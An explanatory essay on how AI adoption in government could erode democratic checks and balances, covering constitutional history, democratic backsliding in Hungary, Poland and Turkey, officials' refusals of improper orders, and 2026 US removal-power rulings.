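# How AI in government could weaken democratic checks and balances

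## What checks limit an executive, and how have elected governments removed them?

The executive is the branch of government that carries out the laws: a president or prime minister, the ministers, and the agencies under them. In a democracy, other institutions can block, delay, expose or reverse what the executive does. These powers are called checks and balances. Most of them took shape when a government could do very little without many people, including clerks to keep files, inspectors to make visits, lawyers to give legal reasons for decisions, and police to enforce them. Governments now give part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI) in benefits agencies, health services, immigration offices and police forces. This could weaken the checks, because they relied a good deal on government work requiring people and time.

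### What each check needs

Suppose a minister tells the benefits agency to stop paying a group of claimants whom the government dislikes, and no law permits it.

The agency's own officials are the first people who can resist the order. Staff have to find the files and send the letters, and a lawyer has to say the order is legal. Any of them can object, stall, resign or talk to an outsider. But they need to understand what the order is for, which a clerk who handles one file at a time may not, and they need some protection against losing their jobs over it. Career civil servants, who are hired on merit and stay when governments change, usually have more of that protection than political appointees.

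If the letters go out anyway, the claimants can sue. Courts are powerful but slow to start, because judges don't act until someone brings a case. A claimant has to find out that the money stopped because of a decision and not a glitch, find a lawyer, and reach a judge before the rent is due. The judge needs a record of the agency's reasons, and protection from a minister who might cut their pay or remove them. The judge also needs officials who will obey the ruling, because a court has no staff of its own to restart the payments.

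A legislature can summon ministers, withhold money or change the law, and in parliamentary systems it can remove the government. It needs information, which the executive mostly holds, and staff who can understand it. It also needs a majority willing to question the executive, and in parliamentary systems the majority is usually the government's own side. Auditors are less partisan but weaker, because they can only report what they find and rely on others to act. A national audit office needs access to the books and computer systems, staff who can understand them, and a head whom the minister can't dismiss at will. American inspectors general, who audit and investigate agencies from within and report to both the agency head and Congress, need the same access, expertise and protection.

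Journalists can publish what everyone else has missed, but only if sources will talk to them and the owners of their news outlets can do without government advertising and licences. Voters are the last check. They can remove the whole government, but only every few years and with one vote that covers every issue. They must also know and care about the claimants, and have an opposition to vote for in an election that the government could lose.

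These checks depend on one another. Voters learn what the government is doing from the press, and the press, auditors and legislative committees learn it from officials. An executive that no longer needs those officials has therefore escaped more than one check, since the same official may well have been the source for both a reporter and an inspector general.

### Friction as a design

Because of all this, a government must take time, use staff, follow procedures and obtain consent before an action takes effect. These requirements are administrative friction, and Americans have argued since 1788 over whether they are a defect.

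In *The Federalist 51*, one of the newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution, Madison (1788) started from the premise that written limits do not hold by themselves. He argued that each branch needs the means to resist the others, and that its members need a personal motive to use those means: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He therefore wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment and pay. He considered elections the primary control on government and the other checks "auxiliary precautions". He applied the same idea to lower offices, which he wanted arranged so that each checks another and every individual's private interest guards the public's rights.

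Federalist No. 51 describes the legislature as the branch that predominates in a republic and suggests that the executive may need strengthening, points that readers who cite Madison against strong presidents tend to overlook. The essay is more useful here for its account of how checks work. They depend on officeholders who have something to lose and whose private interests counter one another's, and a post with no person in it has no such interest.

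Five weeks later, in *The Federalist 70*, Hamilton (1788) argued against dividing the executive. He wrote that a feeble executive carries out the laws badly, and that energy comes first from unity, since one person can act with more decision, secrecy and speed than several. He accepted friction in a legislature, where he thought quick decisions do more harm than good and quarrels between parties encourage deliberation, but he saw no benefit in the executive to offset the harm. He thought a single executive was easier to watch, and his strongest objection to a shared one was that its members can blame each other for decisions, leaving the public unable to censure or remove the right person.

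Hamilton, however, was arguing against executive councils of perhaps six to a dozen members. He said that sharing power among more people gives no security unless there are so many that they would find it difficult to collude. An artful leader can win over a council of ten, but would arguably struggle to win over a civil service of some two million people. If so, the modern bureaucracy provides a kind of safety that Hamilton thought unattainable, though it also gives officials the excuses he complained of.

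The best-known argument for friction between the branches of government is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Myers v. US* (1926). President Woodrow Wilson had removed a postmaster, Frank Myers, without the Senate approval that a law of 1876 required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, himself a former president, held the restriction unconstitutional, as Annenberg Classroom's *President Has Power to Dismiss Executive Officers* recounts. Brandeis wrote that the framers separated the powers "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power", and that they meant the resulting friction to save the people from autocracy. He added that protecting an individual from capricious power, even if that individual was an official, was considered essential to free government at the founding. The majority's view became central to unitary executive theory, which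 holds that the Constitution gives the president control over everyone who exercises executive power.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a Supreme Court majority adopted something close to Brandeis's view that friction protects liberty, and in doing so removed one of Congress's most convenient checks on the executive. Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan citizen, had stayed in the US after his student visa expired, and the immigration service agreed to suspend his deportation. A statute let either house of Congress overrule such decisions on its own. The House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five others, out of 340 cases, without a recorded vote and without distributing the resolution beforehand. The Court struck down this one-house veto. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that "convenience and efficiency are not the primary objectives" of democratic government, and that the framers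 had knowingly chosen the clumsy process of getting a law past both houses and the president. Congress had written 295 such vetoes into 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975, often as a condition of delegating power to agencies, and Justice Lewis Powell observed that the majority's reasoning apparently invalidated every one of them.

There is also a serious case against letting officials slow a government down, because an official who can stall an unlawful order can also stall a lawful and popular one. People who voted for a policy lose out if it is never carried out. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) endorses the complaint that carried Donald Trump to office, that the federal bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire. Delay also falls hardest on people who need something from the state, such as a claimant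 waiting for a first payment.

Distinguishing legal obstruction from plain slowness resolves much of this dispute. In *Chadha*, the justices defended explicit steps that the Constitution lays down, taken by named people who can answer for them, not administrative backlogs. A judge who halts a programme gives reasons, and a higher court can reverse the decision, whereas an office that loses the file gives no reasons. The harder case is an official who delays carrying out an order that she believes to be illegal before any court has ruled on it. She may be wrong about the law, but she is quite often the only check in place at the time.

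### How elected governments took the checks apart

Governments have defeated these institutions without AI. Political scientists call it democratic backsliding when a state weakens the institutions that sustain its democracy. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) called its now typical form executive aggrandizement. An elected executive weakens the checks on its power one at a time, through new laws and appointments that look proper, until the opposition can hardly challenge it. According to the paper, open coups and blatant election-day fraud have declined since the Cold War, while executive aggrandizement has increased. Aggrandizement is harder to resist than coups or fraud because the institutions that should object have usually approved it.

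Hungary is the standard example of an elected government removing checks on its power. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution alone. A law passed that year let ministries dismiss government officials without giving a reason. The Constitutional Court struck it down in February 2011, but ministries had already used it. Parliament meanwhile enlarged that court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats. It then lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, starting in 2012, which removed around 270 of them, roughly a tenth of the bench and a much larger share of the court presidents. A new office under an ally of the governing party chose many of the replacements. Supreme Court president András Baka, who had criticised the changes, lost his post three and a half years early.

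Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won only a bare majority in October 2015, on under 38% of the vote, and could not amend the constitution. Instead, the president, Andrzej Duda, declined to swear in judges whom the previous parliament had elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and swore in others. When the tribunal ruled against the government in March 2016, the prime minister's office did not print the judgment in the official journal. A 2017 law let the justice minister replace the heads of ordinary courts at will for six months, and he replaced about 150 presidents and vice-presidents. Parliament also took over choosing the judges on the council that nominates other judges. In July 2018 a lower retirement age took effect for the Supreme Court, covering 27 of its 72 members.

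Turkey moved far faster. On 16 July 2016, the day after a failed military coup, the authorities suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors, nearly a fifth of the total. Johannes Hahn, the European Union's enlargement commissioner, said the list looked as if it had been prepared beforehand. Under a two-year state of emergency, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by decree, including more than 4,000 judges and prosecutors. Many of those dismissed were named in long annexes to the decrees. In April 2017, while the emergency was still in force, 51% of voters approved a constitution that moved executive power to the president.

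Some of these measures were later reversed. European judges ruled against Hungary's retirement law in November 2012, and parliament set the retirement age at 65 with a long transition, but by then other people held many of the senior posts. In Poland, the Supreme Court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, kept coming to work after the date on which the government considered her retired. The EU's top court ordered a halt to the forced retirements in October 2018, and parliament reinstated the judges within weeks. PiS lost its majority in October 2023, but its successors have struggled to undo its changes to the courts, because presidents allied with PiS have blocked their bills and more than 2,000 judges were appointed through the altered nominating council. In Turkey, a commission reviewed some 127,000 appeals against dismissal and upheld about one in seven.

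Hungary took the longest to remove its government. In April 2026, after sixteen years of Fidesz rule, voters elected the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. This fits the argument of Javier Corrales, a political scientist at Amherst College, in an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, *Prof. Corrales*, that even heavily manipulated elections can stay competitive and that backsliding does not have to end in settled autocracy. But *Democracy in Trouble*, a study that pairs countries where elected leaders dismantled democracy with similar ones where it survived, found that the leaders in the surviving democracies lost office because they had made critical errors, including major policy blunders. Voters are therefore the check that lasts longest, but they seem to need the incumbent to make serious mistakes.

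In all three cases, the decisive steps took few people. Lowering judges' retirement age takes a parliamentary majority and a signature, and no Hungarian judge had to agree to retire. A single office can leave a judgment unpublished. If capturing institutions took only statutes and appointments, AI would add little to it.

The later steps needed many more people, including replacement judges who would rule as the government wanted. Turkey filled its courts with beginners, and by 2020 nearly half of its judges and prosecutors had three years' experience or less. In Poland, PiS could install new court presidents but could not replace the thousands of judges under them, some of whom kept sending questions about the reforms to the EU's court. Purges also need people to identify targets. Turkish intelligence compiled lists of supposed users of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that the government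 tied to the coup plotters, and prosecutors treated being listed as evidence of membership in the plotters' organization. In December 2017 prosecutors conceded that 11,480 phone numbers had been listed by mistake.

A government that has overcome the courts and purged the ministries is still short of officials who are both competent and willing to carry out its orders. It can keep experienced people who may refuse orders, or hire loyal people who can't do the job. AI software that does the missing officials' work would ease that choice, and it could also draw up the lists of officials to dismiss. The narrower and more plausible worry is that AI would help such a government less in taking control than in governing afterwards with the officials who remain.

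### Does AI favour the executive?

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) start from the hypothesis that further advances in AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless specific policies counteract this. Among other reasons, they expect that fast-moving threats from AI will invite emergency measures, surveillance and automated enforcement will grow, presidents will have better propaganda, and secrecy rules will further hide AI systems that are already opaque.

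Their other reasons concern how the institutions are structured. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, could take over much of civil servants' work, and may obey the president's officers perfectly where humans would not. A government can control data centres and the files that make up a model from one place more easily than it can control the skills of a large workforce, which are spread across many people. The executive has the unity that Hamilton praised and can deploy a new tool by order, while members of Congress must first agree among themselves. The executive also carries out more tasks than Congress, so it has more to automate.

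O'Keefe and colleagues describe how AI in government could weaken these same checks. Unlawful orders would meet less resistance. Fewer scandals would surface, since it took people with consciences to expose the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. The executive could finish an action before a court could stop it. Injured citizens might not be able to prove that a government system had acted. These institutions are already under strain. O'Keefe and colleagues cite, among other problems, the mass firing of inspectors general, greater difficulty in getting preliminary injunctions, and government pressure on the media.

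This argument is a hypothesis, and the paper presents it as one. The paper has no measurements of power shifting between branches, and its authors disagree about how much AI a government should use. The weakest part is probably the assumption of perfect obedience, which depends on how companies build the systems and what laws require of them. The point about the number of functions looks stronger. Courts and legislatures can buy the same models, but a judge using one must still wait for a case, while an agency can use it to act on a million files.

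Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI as capable as skilled humans could let the state overpower society or, because private actors have the technology too, leave it too weak to govern. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" in which state and society are strong enough to restrain each other. This balance is separate from the one between branches of government, and both could fail at once. Bullock and colleagues also cite a field evaluation that gives reason for caution about how quickly AI will change government. A government's model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department was still slow and inconsistent in following up because it had no clear process for acting on the flags.

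The best public record of the US government's AI adoption is an annual inventory in which agencies list their AI use cases, each a particular application of AI to a task. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 69%, with 41 agencies reporting. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% because it uses an earlier, lower count for 2024. Part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency's reporting had changed but its use of AI had not. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 use cases.

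Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries with a known status were still in pilot or an earlier stage. But some entries go beyond back-office work. Law enforcement accounts for 170 of the Justice Department's entries and 86 of Homeland Security's. About half of the Social Security Administration's short list supports services and benefits processing, the setting of the invented minister example above.

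Agencies classify 445 of their AI uses as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences for someone. According to the Washington Examiner, Veterans Affairs has the most, with 215, followed by Justice with 114 and Homeland Security with 55. The test is narrower than the Biden administration's, which covered any system that significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that were no longer flagged, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards, which an auditor or a claimant's lawyer would need first.

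By design, the count also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings notes that it also omits any AI brought into agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), does not require agencies to individually list many uses of ordinary commercial software unless they are high-impact. That category is large. Eric Ueland, the budget office's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the major agencies had each given an AI chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

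FedScoop reported that Ueland also suggested AI could read policy documents to keep the agencies' work in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent". Some AI tools already do this. At the Administration for Children and Families, which funds welfare and childcare programmes, two of the listed tools search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Without AI, this work would take many readers, any of whom might object to it.

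## Why does it matter that officials can refuse?

Officials who think an order is wrong or unlawful can delay or block it in several ways, some of which the leader who gave it never learns about.

### How officials hold a leader back

The quietest way to refuse is through discretion, an official's freedom to decide how, or whether, a rule applies to a case. A police officer may let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a welfare worker judges whether an applicant is fit for work. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats and argued that their decisions and routines effectively become the public policy they carry out, as Bovens and Zouridis (2002) recount in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. If a minister wants harsher decisions, a benefits clerk can still read an unclear form in the claimant's favour, and her superiors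 probably won't notice.

Senior officials can advise against a plan, or delay it by asking for another legal opinion. They can also ask for the order in writing, so that the leader can't easily deny it later. In Britain, if a department's top official thinks a spending plan is improper or poor value, she can ask the minister for a written direction, and the national auditor gets a copy. An official can also refuse openly, though she may lose her job if the dismissal rules allow it, or resign, which alerts outsiders that something is wrong.

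Leaders put up with a good deal of resistance from officials because they know less than their staff. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber (1922) compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert, whether the master was a king, a parliament or an elected president. An absolute monarch was in some ways the weakest, since he relied on his officials alone for information. Frederick the Great's decrees abolishing serfdom in Prussia failed because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

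But Weber did not think being indispensable made officials powerful, since slaves had been indispensable too. There were always people hoping for promotion, so a monarch could easily replace an uncooperative official, and usually only officials with money of their own could risk dismissal. He also observed that an administration run by impersonal rules works for whoever gains control of it, so an occupying army needs to replace only the people at the top. If an AI system could read an agency's files and explain its rules to a newcomer, the leader would have one less reason to keep experienced people who object.

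### What refusals have achieved

President Richard Nixon wanted to use the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, against his opponents. His first commissioner, Randolph Thrower, clashed with the White House over requests for political audits, and in January 1971 Nixon asked for his removal, Tax Notes recounts. Johnnie Walters replaced him because the attorney general had promised that Walters would cooperate. Government Executive's *Nixon Sought IRS as Weapon* (1997) reports that on 11 September 1972 Nixon's aide John Dean handed Walters a list of hundreds of people to audit, including staff and donors of George McGovern, Nixon's election opponent that year. According to Time's *More Evidence*, Walters told Dean that acting on the list would be "disastrous", and Treasury Secretary George Shultz told Walters to do nothing. Walters put the list in a safe and gave it to congressional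 investigators the next year.

The refusal worked. A congressional investigation in 1973 found that the IRS had not harassed anyone on the longest of the White House's enemies lists, according to Edwards's history of the lists. Walters left that spring, and his successor, Donald Alexander, announced that if the White House wanted a responsive tax agency, it had appointed the wrong man. Nixon's aides also could not easily bypass the commissioners, because a 1952 reform had abolished all but one of the agency's political appointments, as Tax Notes explains.

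Some smaller requests succeeded. According to Time, in early 1970 an assistant commissioner supplied a report on the tax affairs of Gerald Wallace, whose brother George was campaigning to become governor of Alabama again, and someone in the White House leaked it to a columnist. The Conversation's *The weaponization of the federal government has a long history* describes how the IRS, under pressure, also audited the Democratic party's chairman, Larry O'Brien, during the 1972 campaign, but found only a small underpayment. Auditing hundreds of people would have taken a good part of the agency, rather than the one willing official needed to pass on a file.

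In October 1973 Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, who had demanded the president's tape recordings. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Solicitor General Robert Bork, next in line, dismissed Cox that same evening, in what became known as the Saturday Night Massacre. The refusals delayed the order by only a few hours, but they made it obvious to the public that Nixon was trying to stop the investigation. The outcry pushed him into surrendering some tapes and accepting a new special prosecutor, who won the rest in the Supreme Court. Nixon resigned in August 1974.

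In January 2021, a threat to resign was enough to stop President Trump from appointing a new acting attorney general. Trump was trying to overturn his election defeat and considered giving the job to Jeffrey Clark, a Justice Department official. Clark wanted to send Georgia's leaders a letter falsely claiming that the department had significant concerns about their state's vote. At a meeting on 3 January, the department's leaders warned Trump that they and many others would quit, and he dropped the plan. He had less than three weeks left in office, so he would have had little time to restaff the department.

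In Trump's second term, Erik Siebert, the US attorney (chief federal prosecutor) for eastern Virginia, declined to charge two of the president's adversaries, former FBI director James Comey and New York attorney general Letitia James, citing a lack of credible evidence. Trump replaced him with Lindsey Halligan. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that other career prosecutors refused to take part and that she obtained both indictments alone. In November 2025 a judge found Halligan's appointment invalid and dismissed the charges without considering their substance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed* (2025).

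The career prosecutors' refusal probably decided the outcome. In other districts where Trump's interim picks held office unlawfully, judges had let indictments stand because career prosecutors with valid authority had also worked on them, ABA Journal reported. No such prosecutor had worked on Halligan's indictments. The time limit on the Comey charges had run out by the time the cases were dismissed, and two more grand juries, the panels of citizens who approve serious federal charges, declined to indict James, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Appeals Dismissal of James, Comey Indictments*. The government appealed, and at the September 2026 hearing two of the three judges appeared to agree that the improper appointment doomed the cases, Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* reported.

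Advice has less force than refusal when the leader can reassign the adviser. Maria Medetis Long, a career prosecutor in Miami, led the investigation of John Brennan, a former CIA director and critic of Trump. She told the Justice Department's leaders that the case was too weak to bring, according to KEYT. CNN's *U.S. Justice Department removes lead prosecutor from probe of Trump critic* (2026) reported that the department took her off the investigation in April 2026, after she had resisted pressure to bring charges quickly. Her resistance seems to have delayed the case against Brennan by some months. The US attorney above her, who oversaw a wider inquiry into Trump's opponents, resigned that November. CBS News' *Top DOJ official resigns amid questions surrounding "grand conspiracy" probe* (2026) described that inquiry as plagued by internal disputes.

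Resignations can also leave decisions to people who will comply. In January 2026 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Justice Department leaders pressed the federal prosecutors in Minnesota to investigate her widow, and shut the state's investigators out of the case. Most of the office's leadership resigned on 13 January, The Spokesman-Review reported, including Joe Thompson, who had led its prosecutions of large-scale welfare fraud. *DoJ attorneys resign over decision not to investigate agent in Minneapolis* (Luscombe, 2026) reported that at least four leaders of the department's civil rights division also left over that decision, while the FBI kept investigating Good. *Minnesota* (Ford, 2026) noted that the department denied the resignations were connected to the shooting. Although the public learned what the orders were, Minnesota lost its best-known fraud prosecutor.

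### Fifty officials or one model

The minister's order to stop paying a disliked group of claimants might need 50 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is then 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. If copies of one AI model fill all 50 places and respond alike, they either all comply or all refuse. If the model also has a 5% chance of refusing, the order passes unopposed 95% of the time, even though the model is no more obedient than any one official.

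The 5% refusal rate is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. At 1%, all 50 officials would comply with the order about 60% of the time.

Officials do not decide independently of one another either. They have similar training, rely on the same lawyers, and watch what happens to the first person who objects. Suppose that half of all such orders look harmless to everyone, and that each official has a 10% chance of refusing any order in the other half. The average refusal rate is still 5%, but about half of all orders now pass unopposed. If all 50 officials always thought alike, the figure would be 95%, as it is for the AI. Officials who stand together can also make refusal stronger than this calculation suggests, as they did in January 2021.

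The calculation also leaves out the minister's ability to replace officials who refuse, as Nixon got past Richardson and Ruckelshaus. At a 5% refusal rate, he would have to replace two or three of the 50. But replacements take time to find. On a White House tape from September 1972, Nixon's chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, said that they had put off dismissing officials because they had nobody to fill the posts. With re-election in sight, he proposed leaving the posts empty and claimed that an empty government "wouldn't hurt the world one bit", Tax Notes recounts. A president who emptied the government in 1972 would have had trouble collecting taxes, but one with capable AI might not.

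A single refusal stops an order only if that official's step is essential, such as a signature. Suppose a minister orders 50 clerks to end payments, and each clerk handles a fiftieth of the files and independently has a 5% chance of refusing. Refusals then save 5% of the claimants on average, and the minister gets most of what he wanted. So the 8% figure is better read as the chance that no clerk refuses than as the chance that the order succeeds. If one AI with the same 5% chance of refusing handled all the files, the average would be the same, but the AI would spare everyone one time in twenty and nobody the rest of the time. A clerk who refuses but can't stop the payments from ending can still tell a judge or a reporter why they ended.

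### From case officers to system designers

Dutch agencies took most officials out of routine decisions well before modern AI. Bovens and Zouridis traced this change in two agencies, including the one that handled student grants. In the early years of the grants, officials knew many of the students, judged each one's means and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a 1986 law, they only typed in the forms, and a person reviewed an application only if the student objected.

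Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off, a prosecutor could drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. Then cameras began to photograph number plates, and a central computer sent out fixed fines. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver showed that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

Bovens and Zouridis called the result a system-level bureaucracy. They argued that discretion had moved to the software's designers, who choose how to define vague terms and which databases to link. In one case, designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading of those rules. A leader who wants something improper now needs the cooperation of a small design team instead of hundreds of case managers. The designers may be better placed to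 object than a clerk with one file because they see the whole rule, but there are few of them and they never meet a claimant.

Later studies complicated this account. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reviews work showing that Dutch inspectors behaved strategically to protect their freedom of judgement from enforcement software. Another study it cites found that frontline staff could still interpret the rules, and that computers had hidden this discretion from managers and lawyers but had not moved it elsewhere. Large-scale routine decisions fit the original account better. By 2014, computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The software in both systems had grown over many years, and even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from it, so an official who wanted to object to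 a rule might not be able to find it.

Zouridis and colleagues wrote that software developers appeared to have gained discretion since 2000, although ministers or senior managers still had to approve their proposals. In the same chapter, they predict that AI will in turn replace the developers and data analysts. That would leave discretion with whoever instructs the AI. In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that civil servants make sudden change harder because there are so many of them and they outlast presidents. They write that without these civil servants, someone could turn a welfare programme against one group by changing a single prompt.

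### The case against resistance

Weber's example of successful resistance is officials who kept peasants in serfdom against their king's orders. Officials are no more likely to be right than the leaders they frustrate, and when the leader is elected they have a much weaker claim to decide, because voters can remove a president but not a tax inspector who thinks the president's policy is foolish. Nixon, for example, won in a landslide in 1972. Dean had complained that officials met nearly every effort in sensitive areas with "resistance, delay and the threat of derogatory exposure". Apart from the enemies list, any new government might make the same complaint about staff its opponents had hired.

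Officials can also use their discretion over individual cases cruelly. Dutch officials gave women smaller grants than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Bovens and Zouridis point out that an expert system does not see how a student arrives, and they cite research in which such systems made decisions more legally sound. Discretion allowed clerks to be spiteful as well as kind, and many claimants had no way of knowing which clerk they would get.

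How much this should worry supporters of democracy depends partly on how often officials resist, and the evidence on that is poor. Quiet delay leaves little trace, and compliance is rarely reported. Dean's estimate was based on requests that deserved to fail, and even he once had a source inside the IRS who secretly gave him material. The best-documented refusals come from lawyers and senior officials, who could usually find other work. This fits Weber's remark about officials who can afford to be dismissed, and it suggests that open refusal is rarer among clerks who depend on their salaries. They may resist quietly instead, which is harder to count and to justify.

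Casey's *Political Executive Control of the Administrative State* distinguishes a political executive that steers officials towards its programme but leaves them much of their independence from one that captures the bureaucracy so that officials can no longer challenge it. Most of the refusals above are easier to defend than foot-dragging over policy, because they concerned the use of audits or prosecutions against particular people, and voters who chose Nixon had not chosen to audit McGovern's donors. They were also open enough for a court, Congress or the public to judge them. Schneier and Sanders concede that AI could let new leaders carry out voters' wishes more quickly. But the posts and protections that let officials delay a lawful policy are often the same ones that let them refuse an illegal order, so a government that replaces those officials with software removes both kinds of resistance.

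## Could a president direct the whole bureaucracy through AI?

In 2026, American law moved a long way towards letting presidents dismiss officials at will. But a president still has to find out what officials are doing. AI could help with that, which may matter more than the change in the law.

### The case for one person in charge

Unitary executive theory rests on the opening words of Article II of the Constitution, which give the executive power to "a President", and on a later clause that requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can execute the laws alone, and supporters of the theory argue that if the president can't remove officials who exercise his power, they can use it against his wishes, and voters won't know whom to blame. In 1789 Madison described to the first Congress a "chain of dependence", in which officials of every rank depend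 on the president and the president depends on the public.

Independent officials may not be free of politics either. Officials whom Congress shields from the president tend to depend more on Congress. Chief Justice John Roberts took this point from a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the justices who disagree with him. The main precedent for independent agencies grew out of William Humphrey's dismissal from the Federal Trade Commission in 1933. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggests that Humphrey owed his seat mainly to party loyalty, and perhaps to his ties with timber companies that had suffered from one of the commission's investigations.

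But elections are a blunt way to hold one person responsible for the work of three million people. Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* points out that voters judge a president's record as a whole, and that a second-term president doesn't face them again. It still concedes that unitary executive theory offers more political accountability than independent agencies do. The other objection is that some decisions shouldn't be made to please a president, such as which company to fine or when to raise interest rates. An official who can lose her job over such a decision may do what the president wants without being asked.

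### How the law moved in 2026

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service did not fit his priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld it in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

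Roberts reasoned that the first Congress had recognised the president's power to remove executive officers, and that the 1935 decision depended on the fiction that the FTC exercised no executive power. Today the FTC enforces some 80 statutes, writes binding rules and sues companies for billions of dollars in penalties. Slaughter proposed that judges should accept any reasonable limit on removal. Roberts replied that Congress could then take over the Environmental Protection Agency, or most of the Justice Department, in the same way.

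Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent starts from the point that the Constitution does not mention limits on removal, which she would leave to Congress and the president to settle. As she reads the debates of 1789, the House decided that the president could remove officers but never considered whether Congress could set conditions. More than a dozen presidents have since governed alongside independent agencies. She also argues that letting a president remove members at will defeats the other safeguards, since a president can get around a rule requiring members from both parties by firing the other party's members. The FTC now has two commissioners, both Republicans.

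The majority is more convincing about what the FTC does, which Slaughter barely contested. Its position looks weaker beside *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denies. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains that a lower court kept her in office while she sued. Five justices left that order in place on the narrow ground that the administration had not let Cook argue her case before it tried to fire her, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026). Justice Clarence Thomas, one of four dissenters, called the result an unprecedented incursion on the executive, ABA Journal reported.

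Roberts, who wrote both opinions, placed the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the first national banks, which the founders kept at a distance from the president. Sotomayor asked why the founders' fear of political meddling should protect only agencies that influence the money supply. That question is hard for the majority because the Federal Reserve also does ordinary enforcement and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day.

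Gorsuch voted with the majority, but his separate opinion contains perhaps the most useful warning for thinking about AI. Congress gave independent agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, quite possibly because it thought presidents could not control them. To take those powers back, Congress would in practice need enough votes to override a veto. Gorsuch imagined a business out of favour with the White House that survives an investigation by one agency, then faces a hostile rule from another and a prosecution for an offence that a third has just created. At present, coordinating such a campaign would take many meetings, and anyone in them could reveal it.

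### The officials further down

*Slaughter* concerned the heads of agencies. Most career civil servants can still appeal against dismissal, but the law exempts jobs that involve making or advocating policy, and presidents had long used this exemption for political appointees. Two weeks before he lost the 2020 election, Trump ordered agencies to move career officials who influence policy into an exempt category called Schedule F. Joe Biden revoked the order in January 2021, before any agency had moved staff into Schedule F. Trump revived the category on his first day back in office in 2025 and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career.

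The personnel office estimated that the new category would cover about 50,000 positions, roughly 2% of the federal workforce, and issued the final rule in February 2026. An order in June 2026 covered about 8,000 positions. This is a small share of the workforce, but the category is meant for people who shape policy, and they are often the ones who see an order early enough to object to it.

The administration argues that managers can't remove people who perform badly or resist elected leaders. It cited a survey in which only about a quarter of federal supervisors were confident that they could remove a poor performer. Trump's 2025 order says that officials in the category need not support the president personally or politically, but must carry out his policies faithfully or face dismissal. Unions sued within days, arguing that Congress had meant the exemption for political appointees and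 that a president can't strip career officials of protections they have already earned. Officials in the category also lose outside enforcement of their whistleblower protections.

Schedule Policy/Career makes experienced officials easier to remove. A companion category created in July 2025, Schedule G, lets the president bring in more political appointees to make or promote policy. These appointees are likely to agree with him from the start, and they normally leave when he does.

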